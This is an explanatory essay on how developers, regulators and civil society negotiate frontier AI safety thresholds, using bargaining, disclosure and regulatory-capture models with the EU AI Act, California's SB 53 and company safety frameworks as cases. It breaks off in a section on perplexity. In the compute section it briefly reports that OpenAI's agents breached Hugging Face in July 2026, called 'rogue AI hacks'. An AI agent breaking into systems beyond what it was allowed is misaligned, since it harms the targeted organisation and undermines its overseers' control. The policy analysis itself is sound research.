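# How developers, regulators and civil society negotiate AI safety thresholds

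## What AI safety thresholds are and who negotiates them

An AI safety threshold is a point, set in advance, at which the developer of an AI model must take extra steps, such as adding safeguards, reporting to a government, or halting development or release. Most thresholds concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which only a few companies can build. Companies write some thresholds into their own policies, and legislators write others into law. Many result from talks between the two, in which outside organisations sometimes take part.

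Measurement alone cannot settle where a threshold should lie. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that anyone choosing an acceptable level of risk must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. A company selling a product and a person the product might injure have reason to decide differently, so setting the level involves bargaining as well as engineering.

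### Types of threshold

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text, current to 27 July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider has heavier duties. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can forecast the number of operations before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) put the number of models above the EU's threshold at about 33, whereas drafters of the accompanying code of practice had expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers.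 One provider can have several models, so the mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest.

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, depends on what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed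 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI thus changed its schedule partly because a model might have crossed the threshold, but it also gave a separate security incident as a reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and size of harm. Other industries have used them for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in ten thousand and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

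To apply the same idea to AI, someone has to estimate the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for misuse by treating each route to harm, *j*, separately:

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

Here N_j is the number of attempts in a year, P_j the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h_j the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $60 million. The model has added $40 million, which exceeds a threshold of $30 million in additional harm. The inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues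 offer provisional numbers for cyberattacks, but they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support a number.

That weakness explains why AI companies rely on capability thresholds. Google DeepMind comes closest to a risk threshold with a cyber level that depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", though it gives no figure for "severe". Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two types of threshold. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then map the pathways from a model to harm, and then work out the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That capability would become its day-to-day threshold.

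A red line, by contrast, rules out a use or behaviour of AI whatever the safeguards. The nearest equivalent in European law is the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. According to the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, legislators expanded the list in July 2026 to include systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

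### Safety frameworks, and who sets the level

Most capability thresholds appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy stating its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine contained capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development.

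Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each capability threshold, the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It also lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is probably the reason.

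Discussion of these documents often conflates two questions: whether a developer must have a threshold, and who decides how high it is. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the level. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. But they determine for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, they also decide whether to proceed. Companies that signed the pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit likewise agreed to define their own thresholds, with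 input from home governments "as appropriate", in the UK government's words.

All of these produce developer-set thresholds. The 10^25 line does not: legislators chose the number, and the Commission can amend it.

A duty to set a threshold has some value even when the developer chooses the level. CSET argues that a company that has committed itself in advance cannot quietly raise its risk tolerance just before a release. But the duty constrains developers less than a level set by someone else would, and a government that secures it may have conceded the choice of level. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, but encourage companies to start experimenting now.

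### What each party brings

Developers control the models and the test results. OpenAI based its August judgement on Astra on its own evaluations and expert assessments, and said it would select the AI safety organizations to test the model afterwards. A developer can offer or withhold access, information and a promise of restraint. It can also choose whether to sign an agreement, which matters most where the law does not compel it to take part.

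Governments can use the law to control access to their markets. Soder and Prović note that under the AI Act, a breach can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases the authorities can have a model taken off the market. Governments are also customers, and can write safety conditions into a contract or buy elsewhere. They can also offer developers a clear account of what compliance means, or agree not to legislate.

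Civil society covers organisations outside government and business that act for the public or for an affected group. They supply expertise, and the safety framework began as an idea from one of them, METR. They can also publicise a broken promise, go to court where the law allows, or walk out of a negotiation. The threat to walk out has force when the organisers want to present the result as more than a deal between officials and companies. Organisers often do want this, since the public may distrust such a deal. Soder and Prović cite a survey in which 82% of American voters said that technology executives cannot regulate themselves. Soder and Prović also warn of tokenism, where organisers invite outside groups for show. A group that walks out of such a process loses its chance to comment and may change nothing in the text. Short of a court order, civil society has no direct means of stopping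 a release.

### Four venues

How much these resources count depends on the venue's rules. In a **voluntary pledge**, companies make a public promise that no law enforces. The convenor, often a government, drafts the pledge with the companies it wants to sign. Nobody else has a right to comment. A company can block by declining to sign, and if its absence would embarrass the convenor, it can influence the wording for everyone. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, and that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements. Supporters can also have quite different hopes for the same pledge. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"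 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

A **code of practice under a law** adds detail to duties that are already binding. *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society organisations "may support the process". The European Commission's *Recital 116* also gives civil society a weaker role than providers, with consultation "where appropriate". The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code. Thirteen of them led the work over eleven months, by Soder and Prović's account, and more than 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts. No participant had a formal veto. The Commission judges whether a code is adequate, and could have imposed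 common rules of its own if this one had failed or come too late. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show compliance some other way, probably under closer scrutiny.

Technical standards committees would traditionally have supplied this kind of detail. European bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the law behind the standard. Experts nominated by national standards bodies draft the text. The public can comment through those bodies, which then vote on the text and can reject it. The presumption applies only once the Commission officially cites the standard, which gives the Commission a final check. Soder and Prović describe the process as slow, with limited public input and participation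 fees that can keep out smaller organisations.

In a **legislature**, elected members decide, and a company's refusal to sign makes no difference. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament must both agree to them. In an American state, a legislator introduces the bill, committees amend it, and the governor can veto it. Companies and campaigners may testify, write letters and lobby, but none of them can formally block a bill. Legislators can also reject parts of what the Commission drafts. In its proposal for the AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026, the Commission wanted the start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to depend on its own confirmation that harmonised standards and compliance tools were available. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the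 Parliament both rejected this and set fixed dates instead.

### A test for drift

A party's outside option is what it gets if a negotiation fails. A company that can ignore a pledge and carry on as before has a better outside option than one that would face fines. Texts change during negotiation, and the changes may favour the party with the best outside option. Drift is the movement of a text, from first draft to final form, towards that party's recorded position.

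Testing for bargaining power requires the first draft, the final text, and a record of what each party asked for. The record should date from before the change, because afterwards everyone has a motive to claim that they got what they wanted. Consultation responses, letters and testimony can all be used, though negotiators sometimes ask for more than they expect to get. The researcher then checks, provision by provision, whose position each revision moved toward. Movement in the predicted direction is evidence of bargaining power, but other explanations need to be ruled out.

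Developers would presumably welcome a compute threshold above 10^25, but raising it may be a technical correction. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, so it could rise without any pressure.

A company's influence on a threshold may come from good arguments. If a company shows that nobody can run a proposed test reliably, competent drafters will drop the test, as they would have if a university had made the same point. A useful check is whether equally good arguments from weaker parties also succeed, although people may disagree about whether two arguments are equally good.

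Alternatively, the parties may have **already wanted the same thing**. The fixed dates in the AI Act moved the text towards the Parliament's position, but the Council had also rejected the Commission's mechanism, so the change does not measure the Parliament's strength against the Council. Developers and their critics can also want the same thing. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and a law requiring this would move towards both a developer's recorded position and that of many campaigners.

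The test can also miss influence that developers had before the first draft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute in Oxford, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If legislators begin from documents that developers wrote, the first draft may already be close to what developers want, and the comparison will show little change however much influence they had.

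## Bargaining models: outside options, vetoes and signatures

The test for drift relies on the prediction that a text will move towards the party that loses least if the talks fail. This prediction comes from bargaining theory, whose mathematical form goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash considered two people who could both gain from an agreement but would prefer different ones, and asked what each should expect to get. He assumed that they will not settle on a deal if another would make both better off, that they gain equally if their positions are identical, and that removing options they would not have chosen makes no difference. He proved that only one rule fits these conditions: the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, with each person's gain measured against what they would have without a deal.

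To apply this to a safety threshold, let its strictness, *t*, run from 0 (no threshold) to 1 (the strictest that anyone proposes). The developer's payoff is 1 − t. The public side, which a regulator represents, gets t. If the talks fail, the developer gets d_D and the public side gets d_P. The Nash solution is the value of t that maximises

(1 − t − d_D) × (t − d_P)

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so

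t = (1 + d_P − d_D) / 2

If both sides would get 0.2 without a deal, the agreed strictness t is 0.5. If the developer's outside option then rises to 0.6, perhaps because a new government has dropped a planned law, t falls to 0.3. The two sides would now have 0.8 between them without a deal, so an agreement adds only 0.2, which they split equally. The developer ends up with 0.7 and the public side with 0.3. The developer gains because it needs a deal less, even though it has not made a better argument or threatened anyone.

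Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. The last assumption fits AI badly, because a developer usually knows more than a regulator about its models and what safeguards would cost. Disclosure models address this gap directly. Treating strictness as a single scale is also a simplification, because negotiators can trade across issues. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, and both gain because they value the objects differently. Similarly, a developer might accept a lower capability threshold in return for more time to comply, which would leave both sides better off than bargaining over the level alone.

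The formula also can't tell us the parties' outside options from the threshold alone, because different pairs can produce the same result. Outside options of 0.6 and 0.2 give a strictness of 0.3, but so do 0.5 and 0.1. A weak threshold therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer had a strong outside option. Showing that requires separate evidence of what each party would have got without a deal.

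### Deadlock and walking away

"No deal" can mean that talks drag on in deadlock or that one party walks away and does something else. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, analysed talks as a series of offers and counter-offers, and found that the two cases have different effects. What each side gets during a deadlock belongs in the Nash formula. What a side could get by walking away matters only if it beats the share that side would have got from bargaining anyway, in which case the side gets exactly the value of walking away.

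Suppose each side gets 0.2 during a deadlock and the developer could get 0.6 by leaving. Without that option, it would bargain its way to 0.5. Since 0.6 is better, the regulator has to concede 0.6, which leaves strictness at 0.4. If leaving were worth only 0.45, it would make no difference and strictness would stay at 0.5. The conventional approach puts the value of leaving straight into the Nash formula, which gives a strictness of 0.3 in the first case. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both predictions, and the outside-option prediction did well against the conventional one.

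The right calculation for AI depends on what a developer can do while it negotiates. A company can keep releasing models during talks over a voluntary pledge, so it does about as well in a deadlock as it would by leaving, and the lower figure of 0.3 seems the better guide. A company that could not release anything until it had agreed terms, but could take its product to another country, would be closer to the 0.4 case. A test for drift may therefore find that the text stayed the same after a company's outside option improved, and this would not by itself refute the theory.

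If delay hurts both sides and neither gets anything during a deadlock, the more patient side gets a larger share. When offers follow one another quickly, a developer that discounts the future at half the regulator's rate gets two-thirds of the total, which puts strictness at one-third. A regulator facing a legal deadline may be the less patient side.

Threats are harder to make work. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that a party will dismiss a threat unless the side making it would benefit from carrying it out. By this reasoning, a developer's threat to withdraw a model from Europe should move the Commission only if withdrawing would be better for the company than complying.

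### How a backstop reverses the shift

A backstop is a binding rule that applies to a company if it refuses the negotiated terms. It makes refusal less attractive to the developer and may also leave the public better off if talks fail. In the earlier case, the developer's outside option was 0.6, the public side's was 0.2 and strictness was 0.3. If a legislature will instead pass a law when talks fail, and that law would give the developer 0.1 and the public side 0.5, the formula gives a strictness of 0.7. The two payoffs add up to less than 1 because a law that officials write without the company's help may work poorly for both sides.

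Usually the law is only a possibility. If the chance of its passing is q, and both sides care about average payoffs, then

t = 0.3 + 0.4q

A 50% chance of legislation brings strictness back to 0.5, cancelling the whole effect of the developer's better outside option even if the law never passes.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) works out this logic for pollution. In its model, a regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The firm generally agrees to remove more pollution when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the best level of pollution reduction for society, though it may not.

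Lobbying can change the probability that a law passes. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats both the threatened rule and its chance of adoption as outcomes of politics, including lobbying. In the example above, each ten-percentage-point reduction in the chance of legislation lowers the strictness of the voluntary deal by 0.04. A developer therefore has a reason to lobby against a bill even if it intends to sign a pledge, and a researcher who studies only the negotiations will miss that influence.

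The EU's Code of Practice had the AI Act as its backstop, while the White House Accord had no comparable law behind it. Other things being equal, the models predict stricter terms in the European case. But the two cases also differed in other ways, so comparing the two texts would not isolate the effect of the backstop.

### A voice without a veto

The Nash formula includes the payoffs of the developer and the regulator because a deal needs the consent of both. It has no term for a civil society group that can comment on a deal but not block it. Even if such a group argues well for a strictness of 0.9, it won't affect the result unless it changes the developer's or the regulator's payoffs.

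Civil society can influence the agreement by persuading the regulator that a weak deal is worse than it looked, supplying facts that change what either side wants, or making refusal less attractive. For example, if a public campaign would reduce a company's payoff from failing to reach an agreement by 0.1, the company's outside option falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and strictness rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

Unlike a voice, a veto can force the others to offer a group more, but only if its demands fall within the range that they can accept. With outside options of 0.6 and 0.2, the developer will accept any strictness up to 0.4 and the regulator anything from 0.2 upwards. Suppose a group considers anything below 0.35 worse than no deal. The other two can ignore it and settle at 0.3 if it has only a voice, but they must offer at least 0.35 if it has a veto. A group that held out for 0.5 would get no deal,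 because the developer would leave.

Bargaining models also stop giving a single prediction when a third party's consent is necessary. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe Avner Shaked's example of three players who take turns proposing how to divide a cake and must all agree. If each round of delay reduces the cake's value by no more than half, any division can result from rational play. The outcome then depends on what the players expect of one another, so the models provide no single benchmark for a negotiation in which a developer, a government and a civil society group all hold vetoes.

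Deals between two parties can harm others who have no say. Hansen (1997) modelled voluntary agreements between governments and polluting industries and could not rule out agreements that leave society worse off. Giving the legislature an effective veto reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Collecting signatures

In a voluntary pledge or code, a regulator usually faces several developers and must decide how many signatories it wants. For example, three developers might accept a strictness of at most 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The regulator values both a strict text and many signatories, so it maximises strictness multiplied by the number of signatories.

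| Strictness | Developers that sign | Strictness × signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The regulator picks 0.6 and loses one signature. If it insists on all three, it gets 0.3, and the most reluctant company in effect sets the threshold for everyone. The same thing happens without a unanimity rule if the reluctant company is important enough. Suppose its signature counts as much as three ordinary ones. A text at 0.3 then scores 1.5 and a text at 0.6 still scores 1.2, so the regulator chooses 0.3. Signatures may have given companies some leverage of this kind in Brussels.

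Developers also have reason to bluff. If the middle developer convinces the regulator that its limit is 0.5, the regulator will choose 0.5, which still scores better than either alternative. The developer that would have accepted 0.9 also benefits, without saying anything.

The example treats each company's limit as fixed, but what a company will accept may depend on who else signs. Segerson and Miceli found that when several firms are involved, the temptation to let others bear the cost can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, were more hopeful. In their model, an industry faces an emissions tax if it misses a joint target, and some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. Pollution cuts by two firms help whatever a third does, but a single developer outside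 a pledge might release the very model the pledge was meant to prevent.

### When a weak standard backfires

Companies also bargain with each other after a government has set its rules. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two firms. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist invests to bring the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise or leave unchanged. If either firm abstains, both get nothing.

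In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In one example, the firms share revenue equally and one unit of safety earns one unit of revenue. Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's existing level of 0.5. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, so safety falls to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's drops to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

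A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but the same model can produce larger ones. If the firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the generalist to pull back on safety, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 cannot backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of the model, whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum imposed only on the specialist will backfire.

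Standards on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement to meet the same levels would not have held, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may be why some companies ask for it.

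Whether a developer supports regulation is therefore much less informative than whom it wants the rules to cover. In this example, the generalist earns almost as much from a weak rule on its customers alone (0.245) as from strict rules on both firms (0.25), even though the weak rule lowers safety and the strict rules double it.

The result also depends on customers paying for safety. The basic model has no bystanders, and a firm earns more from a safer product. Laufer and colleagues found both effects again in simulations where firms also invest in performance. Harm to people outside the market still does not affect anyone's profits, though, and those people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The regulator does not bargain, and sets the minimum at the start for reasons outside the model. The model is therefore relevant to where in the supply chain to put a threshold, but it does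 not address how companies might influence the level.

### Regulatory capture

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests. Governments can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, so the firms that gain have good reason to organise. The costs fall on a large public, whose members would each have to spend more effort on the issue than it is worth to them.

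One of Stigler's examples of a numerical safety limit is the weight restrictions that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were longer and the railroads had less to fear from trucks. The limits therefore reflected a public reason, the quality of the roads, as well as private interests.

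Industry influence does not always weaken a rule. In this case, the railroads wanted a stricter limit on others. A large AI developer could similarly favour a demanding threshold that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

Stigler's claim was very broad, and later economists studied how influence works in more detail. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of several channels, including jobs in industry for former officials, lobbying that supplies information, and outright pressure. Some of this influence may be beneficial. In the formal model of *Regulatory capture and quality*, an industry can sway a regulator by producing information that also improves the rules. The industry would produce less information if the regulator were immune to influence, so full immunity is not always best. AI developers are in a fairly similar position, since they run most of the tests on their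 own models.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. They cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view. The letter shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected, though historians have treated it as evidence of capture.

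Their own definition, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is much more demanding. The industry must, by its own intent and action, repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A threshold does not meet this definition just because it suits developers. Applying the definition also requires some account of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading it from the statutes a legislature has passed, and treats capture as a matter of degree. That works for a code or standard that fills in an existing law, but it is less useful for a voluntary pledge, which has no statute behind it, or for a bill, where legislators are still arguing about what the public interest is.

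Capture theory also features in political arguments about whether to regulate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler to argue that large technology companies will probably shape any rules aimed specifically at them, so legislators should mostly rely on general law. Carpenter and Moss object to this kind of reasoning because, even if capture is a real danger, it may be possible to limit it without giving up on regulation.

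### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), written when both had ties to OpenAI, Clark and Hadfield proposed that a government license several private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would devise their own methods and compete on cost and efficiency. The government would audit the results and could withdraw a licence, which would keep the regulators from competing by being lenient.

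Clark and Hadfield accept that a private regulator might help its customers cheat to keep them. But they argue that the design could make capture easier to control, because a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies and would have several sources of expertise. Rival regulators would also have a motive to expose cheating. They discuss credit rating agencies, the private firms that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, as a case where such a mixed system failed. They also acknowledge that two or three frontier AI developers are too few customers to sustain a competitive market of regulators. And since the government still chooses the outcomes, companies could shift their lobbying to that choice.

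*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, regulators decide whether to invest in good detection methods, and companies see this decision before choosing whether to develop AI safely. If the government pays a bounty for each violation caught, regulators stop investing, because a regulator good enough to deter every company catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

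The simulations use 50 AI companies and 50 regulators, far more than there are at the frontier. The payment scheme also requires the government to be able to tell when a regulator has missed something, so the government needs some ability of its own to examine the models.

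## What developers know and regulators do not

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, so a government that sets a threshold depends heavily on what they choose to tell it, including how much computing power a model took and what a safeguard would cost. Economists have two standard ways to model this situation. In one, the regulator cannot check what the developer tells it. In the other, the regulator can check whatever it is told but cannot force the developer to disclose information.

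### Claims that a regulator cannot check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard treatment of cheap talk, in which an informed party sends a message that is free to send and proves nothing, and an uninformed party acts on it. A developer engages in cheap talk when it assures officials in a meeting that its model is harmless.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The regulator wants a strictness equal to the danger, and the developer wants it lower by 0.1. If the regulator believed exact reports, a developer whose model had a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the strictness it wanted. A regulator that foresaw this would add 0.1 to every report, the developer would lower its reports further, and eventually the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures.

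Vaguer messages can still be honest. Let the developer report only that the danger is "low", meaning below 0.7, or "high". The regulator responds with the average of each range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose model sits exactly at 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6, halfway between the two responses, so it does not care which message it sends. Below 0.7 it prefers the response to "low" and above 0.7 the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wants strictness lower by b, the number of distinct messages it can honestly use is the largest whole number N for which

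2N(N − 1)b < 1

Five messages are possible when b is 0.02, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so it conveys no information.

The developer does not benefit from this vagueness. Averaged over all possible models, strictness is 0.5 whether the reports are exact or vague, but vague reports make the rules fit each model less well.

The example generously assumes that a company with a very dangerous model wants a fairly strict threshold, perhaps because a catastrophe would ruin the company too. The developer in the earlier bargaining example always preferred a less strict threshold, and a regulator would learn nothing from such a company's unchecked assurances.

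### Test results that a developer can withhold

In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom considered evidence that the informed party can withhold but cannot fake. Suppose four developers test their models and get risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The regulator knows the four scores but not which developer has which, and it sets stricter rules for models it believes are riskier. If no developer publishes its score, the regulator treats each model as average, at 25. The developers with 10 and 20 therefore do better by publishing. The remaining two now average 35, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the developer with 40 is still silent, so the regulator can infer its score and learns all four without requiring anyone to disclose.

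The argument fails when a developer may have nothing to disclose, as Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). The example can be doubled to eight models, two at each score, with one of each pair tested and the other not. Outsiders cannot tell which. The tested models with 10 and 20 still publish. The six silent models are the four untested ones, whose true scores add up to 100, and the tested ones with 30 and 40. Their average is 170 / 6, or about 28. The developers that scored 30 and 40 would hurt themselves by publishing scores above that average, so they stay silent and pass for companies that haven't run the test. As a result, untested models with low risk get stricter rules than their risk warrants.

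If nine in ten models had gone through the test, not publishing would look worse, and the developers with a score of 30 would publish after all. A rule that makes companies run a test and register that they ran it can therefore bring out results even without a duty to publish them. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that a seller who must reveal every result may prefer not to test, so a duty to publish on its own may bring out fewer results.

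Publishing also has a drawback, because competitors read the results too. In the example with four developers, a drawback equivalent to 6 points is enough to stop the developer with 30 from publishing, because publishing would leave it at 36, which is worse than the 35 it gets by saying nothing.

Outsiders can conclude little when a developer does not publish a risk assessment. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some on "loss of control", as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI might have withheld bad results, as Milgrom's reasoning implies, but it might equally have been late finishing the assessments or never have started them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

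### How much computing power Claude took

AI laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to estimate it. Anthropic disclosed some information about its own on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

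California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and amendments agreed between the legislature and the governor brought its definitions close to California's. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work from the original training run to later stages.

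*backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification from McCandlish that Anthropic's figure also includes the second stage, meaning reinforcement learning and other post-training. Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and probably New York's.

The laws may still apply to Anthropic as a company. A commenter on the same post points out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having exceeded 10^26, and in California a single such model makes its developer a frontier developer. Anthropic would then need a safety framework, but the duties to publish a report at release and to notify the state of serious incidents would apply only to models above the threshold.

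There is some doubt about which computing counts toward a model's total. California's definition does not mention computing used to generate training data with another model, whereas Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation. The same model could therefore have a higher official total in the EU than in California.

California's legislators could not have had these figures when they passed SB 53 in 2025, because the models did not exist yet. They mostly lacked reliable figures for 2025 models too, and set the threshold using what developers and outside estimators had made public. McCandlish argues that a rule relying on the 10^26 threshold alone has already missed a serious case, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that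 Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, called it a mistake that the law did not cover that hack.

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A proposal is more credible when it would burden the company making it. But McCandlish also concedes that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures, so neither Anthropic nor a regulator can be sure which developers the lower threshold would affect most.

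### Bargaining over the yardstick

A developer can influence a threshold by shaping what it measures, without discussing its level. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a new measure, perplexity. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the probability that the model typically gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that typically gave that token a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

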